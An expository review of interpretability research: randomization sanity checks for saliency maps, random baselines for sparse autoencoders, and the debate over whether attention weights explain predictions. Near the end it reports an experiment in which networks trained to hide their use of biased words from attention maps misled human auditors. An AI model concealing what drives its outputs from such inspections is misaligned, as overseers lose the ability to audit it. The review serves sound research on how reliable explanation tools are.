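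If the two tasks are equally common, an intact digit is twice as likely to come from ordinary digit recognition, where every digit is intact, as from the new task, so the weights in the formula are 2/3 and 1/3. For guided backpropagation, the difference is about zero for digit recognition and far from zero for the new task, so the weighted average is not zero and the method passes.

Calling this confounding is a little misleading. Adebayo and colleagues took an image and changed the network's weights themselves, so the task did not influence which of the two networks they used. Their result for digit recognition is correct, but it is only one term of the sum, and a method that ignored the network would give zero in every term.

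In another of the new tasks, some of the MNIST images contain an added rectangle or empty circle. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The most realistic task uses pairs of small photographs. One photograph shows an acorn, an espresso, a banana, an ice cream or a gondola, and the other shows something from a second group, such as a baboon or a payphone. Only the object from the first group determines the label. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 network classified about 77% of the pairs correctly, and both methods highlighted the espresso and not the baboon beside it. The maps covered both photographs for the same network before fine-tuning and for a random one.

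Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. Their evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, and it does not refute the criticism that guided backpropagation hardly depends on the layers that determine the class. The networks in these experiments were trained differently, so their convolutional filters also differed. A map could leave out the baboon because fine-tuning had made the filters less responsive to baboons. A stricter test would use one network and two objects that both matter, and compare the maps for the two classes, as Sixt and colleagues did with the cat and the dog.

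Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that a map should depend on the model, but they worry that once the tasks vary, the test becomes so easy to pass that it no longer distinguishes between methods. They suggest building tasks for which the right map is known and finding which method does best on each.

### Images and text

The outcome can also depend on the kind of input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the cascading test on integrated gradients with two networks, an Inception image classifier and the language model BERT, which they had fine-tuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They compared the full method with a version that leaves out the multiplication by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ and keeps only the average gradient.

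On images, the maps made without multiplying by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ looked random from about the third step of the cascade. Their SSIM with the original map was roughly half that of the full method, whose maps all share this factor. On text, both versions changed completely as soon as the first layer was random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this change with cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional maps and near 0 for unrelated ones, and the median was close to 0.

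They attribute the difference to how words enter a network. Each word becomes a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. Suppose the list has only three numbers, for which xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is 2, −1 and 1. With average gradients of 1, 1 and 2, the word scores 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. With random gradients of −1, 1 and 0.5, it scores −2 − 1 + 0.5 = −2.5. The multiplier xᵢ − x̄ᵢ determines the result for a black pixel but not for a word, because the word's positive and negative terms cancel differently when the gradients change.

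But part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they calculated the Spearman rank correlation for images, it fell to about zero once the last layer was randomized, with or without the multiplier. Its median on text was also close to zero, so integrated gradients passes by this measure for both images and text. They advise looking at a map with and without the multiplier to see how much of the picture is just the input.

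### Methods that fail here and do well elsewhere

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the randomization test with a masking test, which hides a map's highest-ranked pixels to see how far the output falls. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. For each map, they took the 30 15-pixel-wide patches with the highest average scores and replaced them one by one with the same patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. Replacing the patches ranked highest by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the network's output much more than replacing those ranked highest by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Yet guided backpropagation did worse than all three gradient methods in the cascading randomization test when the maps were compared by SSIM.

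Binder and colleagues acknowledge that masking is an imperfect test, because it produces unusual images and the results depend on how one hides a patch. Blurring may also favor guided backpropagation, whose maps follow the sharp edges that blurring removes. Even a plain edge detector might do well for the same reason, but Binder and colleagues did not include one in the comparison. Still, a masking test examines the trained network that people intend to use, whereas Binder and colleagues find it hard to say what a comparison with a partly randomized network measures about the trained one.

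They give two main reasons why the tests disagree: noisy maps score well on the randomization test, and randomizing the upper layers changes less of the network than it seems to.

### How noise lowers the similarity score

For two patches A and B at the same place in two maps, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are small. The first factor is never larger than 1. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero, and SSIM can be no larger than

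C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Suppose both patches have a variance of 0.01 and C₂ is 0.0009, its usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. The bound is then 0.0009 / 0.0209, or about 0.04. If the patches had a covariance of 0.005 (a correlation of 0.5), SSIM could be as high as 0.0109 / 0.0209, or about 0.52.

Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM. A program that filled every map with fresh random numbers, without using the network, would therefore get an almost perfect score in the randomization test. Replacing SSIM with another measure does not help much. Two unrelated maps have a rank correlation of zero, the lowest possible value unless the maps are negatively related. The mean squared difference likewise rewards unrelated maps. If each map is scaled so that its squared scores average 1, two unrelated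 maps whose scores average zero have a mean squared difference of 1 + 1 = 2. Binder and colleagues measured values close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients.

In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies from pixel to pixel much like random noise, although it depends on the weights and is always the same for a given network and image. How much a gradient map changes under randomization depends on both this pixel-to-pixel variation and what the network has learned, and the similarity score cannot separate the two. A smoother method may therefore get a worse score even if it is just as sensitive to the weights.

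### What the network keeps when its upper layers are random

The cascade starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Binder and colleagues write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, g(φ(x)) does not either, whatever g is. An accurate map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, so the two maps will be somewhat alike.

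They saw this when they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest. In LRP maps, a golf ball, the hole and the flagstick stood out before and after randomization, while the grass stayed dark. The grass was already dark in a map of the activations at layer 12, which involves no random weights.

In some networks, randomizing a layer changes even the output less than one might expect. A residual network, or ResNet, has skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer's weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their earlier values. LRP can separate the contribution of the skip connection from that of the weights. The weights' contribution changed a great deal, but the skip connection's contribution was larger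 and hardly changed, so the map as a whole looked much the same. That seems right, since the network's output was also much the same. This argument applies mainly to randomizing single layers, because in a full cascade the output layer is random from the first step and the network's predictions are no better than chance.

The upper layers also tend to preserve which activations matter most, even when their weights are random. Suppose a neuron receives ten activations of 5 and ten of 1, and multiplies each by a random weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The weighted sum of the large activations then has a standard deviation of σ√(10 × 5²), about 15.8σ, and the weighted sum of the small ones has a standard deviation of σ√10, about 3.2σ. The small activations therefore usually have less effect on the neuron's total than the large ones.

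More generally, let every large activation be at least K times any small one, and let there be n_L large and n_S small activations. The ratio of the two totals follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. If the large activations' total is positive, the probability that the small ones equal or exceed it is at most

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L / n_S))

With K = 5 and groups of equal size, this probability is 6.3%. If all the activations were equally large, it would be 25%. The theorem in the paper's main text gives the formula as the probability that the large total is positive and the small total overtakes it, but that probability is half as large, 3.1% in the example. The proof in the supplement conditions on the large total being positive, and the formula is correct for that case.

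Large activations lose their advantage if there are enough small ones. With 25 times as many small activations as large ones, the probability is back at 25% for K = 5. Binder and colleagues therefore estimated the probability from the activations of three trained networks and found that it was generally low. They infer that regions with large activations will usually dominate an accurate map even when the layers above are random, particularly if the map drops the signs.

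This is a good argument against expecting the maps to become completely different, but it does not fully defend guided backpropagation. The theorem concerns a single neuron. Extending it from activations to maps also requires that the method give a higher score to an input that contributes more to a neuron. Binder and colleagues prove this for gradient times input, Shapley values and one family of LRP rules, but not for guided backpropagation. The argument also doesn't establish how similar the maps should be. And some of the evidence against these methods involves no random weights. Positive-only LRP gave nearly the same map for the cat as for the dog in a fully trained network, so leftover structure from a half-random network cannot explain the similarity.

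### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the randomization test, also called the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT).

Smooth MPRT reduces noise in the maps before comparing them, in effect by applying SmoothGrad to every method. It averages the maps of N noisy copies of the image, once for the trained network and once for the randomized one, then calculates the SSIM between the two averages. Hedström and colleagues tried up to 300 copies and recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that.

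With 50 copies instead of one, the SSIM of the gradient methods rose strongly, meaning they did worse, while guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP hardly changed. This would be expected if noise had been helping the gradient methods. However, the largest gap between any two of the seven methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging 50 maps removes most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. But with averaging, the test no longer applies to the maps a practitioner would see.

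Smooth MPRT also randomizes the layers in reverse order, starting nearest the input, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, so that the trained features disappear first. Hedström and colleagues compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance as soon as one layer was random, but the maps changed faster when randomization started at the input. Even guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomization, changed substantially. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

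The reversed order, which randomizes the early layers first, is easier to pass because it tests only whether a map depends on the features the network extracts. It doesn't test whether the map depends on how the later layers turn those features into a class, so the easier pass has little to do with fairness.

Efficient MPRT does without a similarity score. It makes one map for the trained network and one for a fully random network, and measures how disorderly each is. To do this, it sorts the scores in a map into 100 bins, calculates the fraction pᵢ of scores in each bin, and takes the entropy:

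ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The test result is the relative increase in entropy, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained. For example, if 90% of a trained network's scores are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33, using natural logarithms. If the random network's scores are spread evenly over four bins, the entropy is 1.39, and the result is about 3.3. The idea is that a random network is less certain about the class, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly too.

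Entropy does not depend on where the scores are. If the random network's map had the same scores as the trained network's but on different pixels, the result would be zero, even if the highlighted area had moved from the bird to the sky. Efficient MPRT avoids the problem with similarity scores by not comparing the maps pixel by pixel, so it tests something different from the original test.

Hedström and colleagues applied a revised randomization test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method ranked best on all four. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. The researchers also included maps made of random numbers, which should rank last. These ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or ε-LRP ranked slightly lower still. Grad-CAM was one of the two clear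 passes in the original tests, so the original and revised tests probably don't measure the same quality.

They also tested how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give the same results and rankings after slight changes to the images or the weights, but different ones after drastic changes. One of the new versions scored highest in each of 16 settings, Efficient MPRT in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven. However, the differences were often smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the highest score was 0.74, where 1 means perfectly reliable.

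### A yes-or-no test

Binder and colleagues agree that changing a network's weights should change its behaviour and therefore its explanations, and they would keep the randomization test to find out whether a method's maps respond at all. They object to using the size of the response to rank the methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues were also careful about what a failure shows, holding that an insensitive method is unsuitable only for tasks in which the insensitivity matters. But Hedström and colleagues describe the original test as one in which a faster drop in similarity means a more faithful method, and other researchers have used it that way.

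A randomization test excludes very few methods if it is scored only as pass or fail. All the methods that Hedström and colleagues examined, including guided backpropagation, responded to randomization to some degree and so passed. An edge detector would fail, as would any other program that never uses the weights. The result also depends on which weights one randomizes. Guided backpropagation passes if all the weights are randomized but fails if only those that determine the class are. The fail is the relevant result for someone who wants to know why the network labeled an image "junco" rather than another bird.

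Most results fall between identical and unrelated maps. A score such as an SSIM of 0.4 means little unless we know how similar accurate maps of the two networks would be, and we know that only for specially built tasks like the pairs of photographs.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders, which analyse a language model's internal activations instead of scoring its input. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few of its many thousands of "features". A language model then describes in words what each feature responds to, and the description scores well if it predicts which texts will activate the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language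 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The scores were often similar, especially for the larger models, but the features differed. In the random copies they mostly responded to one word or a few, even in late layers, whereas in the trained models they became less tied to particular words from layer to layer. A random network's activations still depend on which word it received, so "responds to the word *river*" can accurately describe a feature in both networks, just as the digit can be the right thing to highlight for both networks on MNIST. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not prove that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned, but they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing.

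Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. Their best baseline scored close to a fully trained autoencoder, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's factual answers. But this baseline was partly trained. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and training could move it as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The learned component could therefore be up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the feature's length. Baselines with completely fixed directions did worse. In one comparison, they explained 58% of the variance in the activations, against 79% for the partly fixed version and 85% for full training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures,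 not of autoencoders as such.

Some measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares several measures on labelled photographs. Some dropped sharply for an untrained autoencoder, as they should, but one scored it higher than the trained ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a random encoder with the same number of features, and about as many active at a time, was clearly worse at matching symbols than the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons for every interpretability method but calls them "a low bar". It also proposes less drastic controls, such as randomizing a single block of the network or using a partly trained copy, because each tests a different explanation of the same result.

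## Testing whether attention weights explain a prediction

A randomization test changes a network and checks whether its saliency maps change. Attention weights are a map of the input, but the network also uses them to compute its prediction. Researchers can therefore also change the weights and check whether the prediction changes.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, changed the attention weights in several kinds of text model and found that the prediction often stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the experiment proves less than it seems to, and proposed four tests of their own.

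### How a classifier computes attention weights

Most of the networks in this dispute are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and update a running summary. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions. For each word t, it produces a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state, which represents the word and whatever the network has kept from the words around it.

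The attention layer combines these hidden states into one. It first gives each of them a score,

eₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ + b)

where the network learns v, W and b during training. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer uses these weights to average the hidden states, and the output layer turns the average into a probability:

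c = Σₜ αₜhₜ and ŷ = σ(θ · c)

Here θ is another list of learned numbers, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Attention weights look like a ready-made saliency map, because the network already computes one for each word. If "drags" has a weight of 0.6 in a film review, it is natural to conclude that the network classified the review as negative mainly because of that word. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk looking back on the dispute, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recalled that they had both come to the question from medical applications. Jain wanted to help curators find the relevant passage in a document, and Wiegreffe had worked on assigning diagnostic codes to hospital notes.

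An attention map can be misleading because it shows only the weights αₜ. Since θ · c = Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ), each position's contribution to the total also depends on θ · hₜ. Suppose "superb" and "drags" each have a weight of 0.5, and θ · hₜ is −1 for "superb" and 3 for "drags", where positive numbers favour the label "negative". The two positions then add −0.5 and 1.5. The map shows equal weights for the two words, even though they push the prediction in opposite directions.

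The other reason is that hₜ represents other words as well as word t. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a plain-language account of their work, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) give the example of a vector for "movie" that is 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good". A high weight on this vector does not mean that the word "movie" mattered that much.

### Agreement and exclusivity

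Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the second requirement exclusivity. Jain and Wallace tested both requirements on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

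To test the first requirement, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with the gradient and with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is removed. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the bidirectional LSTM, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and class. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words.

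Jain and Wallace concede that long texts contain many irrelevant words whose arbitrary order lowers τ. But the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out scores, which was clearly higher on every dataset but one. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing.

Others have since questioned whether explanation methods should have to agree. Neely and colleagues (2021) found that LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods agreed only slightly with one another (described in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022). They concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion at all. If two maps that are supposed to measure the same thing disagree, at least one of them measures it poorly, but the disagreement does not show which.

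Jain and Wallace tested exclusivity in two ways. They shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For each text, they also searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

This requires a distance between predictions and another between sets of attention weights. For predictions they used the total variation distance,

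TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − ŷ′ᵢ|

where i runs over the classes. With two classes, this is simply the change in the probability of either one. For attention weights they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m)

where m is the average of α and α′, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and ln 2, about 0.69, when no word has any weight in both sets. If two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and then trade places, the JSD is 0.37.

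For one film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", an LSTM gave "waste" a high attention weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Adversarial weights that favoured the word "was" produced the same probability, and shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. For many texts, the search for adversarial weights found ones whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

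The clearest exception was a set of hospital notes in which the network had to detect diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these notes indicate diabetes almost conclusively.

### Why different weights can give the same output

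The simplest case is a text of two words with the same hidden state, h₁ = h₂ = h. The average is then

c = α₁h + α₂h = (α₁ + α₂)h = h

because the weights sum to one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give exactly the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and a map that highlights the first word has no better claim to explain the prediction than one that highlights the second.

Real hidden states are rarely identical, but they can be very similar, since each summarizes much the same text. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and their mean. Conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 for LSTMs on a range of datasets. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions.

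They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity. On IMDb, conicity fell to 0.08, while accuracy dropped only from 89.5% to 88.5%. In these networks, shuffling the attention weights did change the output, and the weights agreed better with the gradient. So whether attention weights fail Jain and Wallace's tests depends on the particular trained network, and a designer can influence the result.

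Different weights can give the same output even when the hidden states differ. Suppose θ · hₜ is 4, 2 and 0 for three words. Weights of ½, 0 and ½ give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The two sets put weight on entirely different words, so their JSD is the highest possible. A two-class classifier reduces the whole text to this single total. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that an average IMDb review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one number to match. They were therefore not surprised that Jain and Wallace found such alternative weights.

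### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that the attention layer is a trained part of the network, so its output cannot be swapped freely. The network learned its scoring rule together with its hidden states and output layer, so these parts depend on each other. Jain and Wallace bypassed this rule and chose new weights for each text separately. They did not show that any trained network would produce those weights, let alone do so consistently for thousands of texts.

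Their other objection is that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. If a review contains both "dull" and "drags", either word might be enough for the label "negative". A map highlighting "drags" is not false just because a map highlighting "dull" would also fit the prediction.

Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that the attention layer might assign the adversarial weights a low probability. They had also acknowledged that a prediction might have several good explanations, though they thought a model should then highlight all of them. As Jain and Wiegreffe recount, Jain later accepted that the trained attention layer is the right thing to study, but asked why, in that case, researchers publish heat maps of a few examples. Jain also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention identifies the one the model used.

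The first objection is strong against treating adversarial weights as a rival explanation, because no network had produced them. It is weaker against the shuffling experiment. If shuffling the weights hardly changes the output, then it did not matter much in that trained network which words had the high weights, whatever rule had assigned them. The second objection is reasonable if a map only has to offer a plausible justification, but someone debugging a network wants to know which word the network used when either of two would have been enough for the prediction.

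### Uniform weights and random seeds

All four of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests use bidirectional LSTMs that sort texts into two classes, and none involves human participants. The six datasets include hospital notes (Diabetes, and Anemia, where the classes are chronic and acute), film reviews (IMDb and the shorter SST) and news (AG News). Wiegreffe and Pinter report F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the network finds, and have a maximum of 1.

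To test whether the network needs attention at all, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version that gives every word the same weight. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia. It fell less on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879) and SST (0.831 to 0.822), and barely changed on AG News (0.964 to 0.960). They excluded AG News and 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages about baseball and hockey, from the remaining tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations between attention and the gradient, 0.08 and 0.13, had come from 20 Newsgroups.

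If a network trained with uniform attention weights performs only slightly worse than the original, this shows only that some network can do well without learned attention weights. The original network may still depend on its own weights, since the other network had all of training to adapt to uniform ones. A large drop in performance shows that learned attention improves the predictions, but the weights may still rank the words misleadingly.

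Another test measures how much attention weights vary when only the random seed changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network with eight seeds, which set the random numbers that training starts from. On SST, the attention weights were similar across seeds, but on Diabetes they varied widely for the notes without diabetes. It is therefore less impressive that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those notes.

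This gives the divergence scores a baseline, which the randomization tests for images often lacked. But it does not show whether any of the eight maps is faithful. Networks with different seeds may have learned to use different words, in which case their maps should differ. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the result can also be used as evidence against attention, because weights that vary this much between networks with similar predictions may not explain those predictions well.

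### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, the adversary, to imitate the original network's predictions with different attention weights. For each text, training minimizes

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a stands for the adversary and b for the original network. The first term punishes different predictions and the second rewards different attention weights. The number λ sets the balance between them. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to produce one set of learned parameters that works for every text.

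Among the adversaries whose attention weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of more than 0.4, these had the best F1 scores:

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Difference in predictions (TVD) | Difference in attention (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
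| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Trained networks with very different attention weights can make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained imitators with λ = 0, which gave them no incentive to change the attention weights. These imitators' predictions differed from the original network's by 0.012 on Diabetes and 0.011 on IMDb, so pushing the attention weights far apart raised the difference by only 0.003 on each dataset.

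The trained adversaries had less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search. For a phrase beginning "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on a single word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1. On some datasets, moving the attention weights further from the originals also substantially lowered F1. On Diabetes, a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.646 brought F1 down to 0.690, below that of the network with uniform weights. On SST, the adversary could reach a JSD of 0.62 with almost no loss in F1.

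The adversary shows that the data and the architecture do not determine the attention weights. The original network's weights could still describe that network correctly, because the adversary has its own hidden states. The adversary's LSTM might carry the information from "brilliant" over to the hidden state of "and", and its attention layer might then give the weight to "and". Both networks would be using "brilliant", and both sets of weights would correctly record which hidden states went into the average, but it would be a mistake to read the adversary's weights as showing which words it used.

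According to Bibal and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace compare explanations of similar decisions on a single text, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter consider whole models and whether two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way.

### Attention weights as guides for a simpler network

The remaining test checks whether attention weights are informative outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, with no access to its neighbours. They imposed a fixed set of weights on each text and trained the small network to classify the texts using these weights. If the weights pick out words that matter for the label, they should help. For comparison, one version learned its own attention weights. The F1 scores were:

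| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the small network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with its own. With the LSTM's weights, it even outperformed the full LSTM with uniform weights. This is good evidence that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary.

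The adversary's weights were much worse guides on three of the datasets. On SST they led to an F1 of 0.592, whereas labeling every review positive would give about 0.67. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that an adversary can copy the original model's decisions, but its weights lose some of what the original learned about which words are useful.

Anemia is the exception, with 0.932 for the adversary and 0.931 for the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, where most notes are positive and positive notes tend to contain a few telltale words that an adversary cannot easily ignore. The adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the original's, with an average JSD of about 0.58, against more than 0.61 on the other datasets. The explanation is plausible, but the gap between 0.58 and 0.61 is small for such a large difference in results.

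The adversaries used as guides were also more extreme than the ones that matched the original's F1 so closely. Wiegreffe and Pinter set λ to 0.001 for the guides on every dataset. On Diabetes, this produced the adversary whose F1 had fallen to 0.690, so it may have failed as a guide partly because it was a worse classifier. That does not apply to IMDb, where the adversary still scored 0.905 but the small network guided by its weights scored only 0.700.

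Even there, the result is weak evidence about faithfulness. If the adversary's LSTM has moved the information from "brilliant" to "and", a high weight on "and" correctly reflects what the adversary did, but it doesn't help a network that sees only the word "and". Conversely, a dictionary of positive and negative words would probably be a decent guide on IMDb, but it wouldn't be faithful, because it has no connection to the LSTM.

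Weights can also encode the label instead of marking the evidence for it. The LSTM reads the whole text before it assigns them, so it could put the weight on a comma in positive reviews and on a full stop in negative ones, and the small network could learn this code. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call such effects combinatorial shortcuts, because the weights carry extra information that later layers can use. They consider this one of the causes of high weights on punctuation and words with little meaning. Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTMs trained on Amazon reviews gave 34% of their attention to punctuation marks, which made up only 10.5% of the text.

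Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that adversaries exist for some tasks, which should discourage anyone from treating attention weights as the one faithful account of a prediction. But they also find that the weights contain information about how words relate to labels, which an adversary cannot easily reproduce. They recommend running the tests on each new model and task. They think neither paper affects attention maps meant only as plausible justifications, though evaluating those would require human judges.

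### Removing and hiding attention

Working independently of Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, requiring attention weights to identify important hidden states rather than important words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Most of their classifiers sorted reviews by rating or questions by topic, with five or ten possible classes.

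Serrano and Smith found that removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in networks that apply attention to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of the documents, even though most of these had ten sentences or fewer. They then removed weights in descending order until the class changed, ranking them either by size or by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every network whose hidden states mixed in other words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the size ranking did. In networks without such mixing, the two rankings worked about equally well.

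Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection applies here too, since the attention layer never produced the altered weights. But the test altered the weights in the same way for both rankings, so the objection cannot easily explain why one did better. The results also fit Jain and Wallace's finding that attention matches the gradient much more closely when each word has a separate representation.

Pruthi and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that is more worrying for practitioners. As Bibal and colleagues describe it, Pruthi's team used datasets with a gender bias, which led networks to rely heavily on "impermissible" words such as pronouns. The team penalized attention to these words during training. The networks kept using the words, but they no longer showed up in the attention maps, and people who looked at the maps wrongly believed that the networks were unbiased.

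This is stronger evidence than Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, because the experimenters knew which words the networks needed. An LSTM can use a pronoun while giving it little attention by copying the pronoun's information into the hidden state of the next word. Even without this copying, a network can compensate for a small attention weight with a large θ · hₜ. A weight of 0.001 with a θ · hₜ of 1,000 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 with a θ · hₜ of 2. Anyone who uses attention maps to audit a model for bias therefore has to trust whoever trained it.

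### Different tasks and different methods

Whether attention weights explain a prediction also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found attention to be much less important for classifying a single text than for tasks with two texts, such as translation or natural language inference, where changing the learned weights made performance much worse. Similarly, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training method produced different attention weights for classification but failed to do so for question answering and natural language inference. Much of the case against attention as an explanation may therefore come from tasks in which attention contributed little to the networks' performance.

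Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. The goal in most papers in the debate is to show a model's developer which input words mattered most. Saliency methods such as integrated gradients and LRP are designed for this, and they follow the whole calculation from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe a single step in the middle. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova add that researchers often judge attention by comparing it with gradients, in which case they might as well use the gradients.

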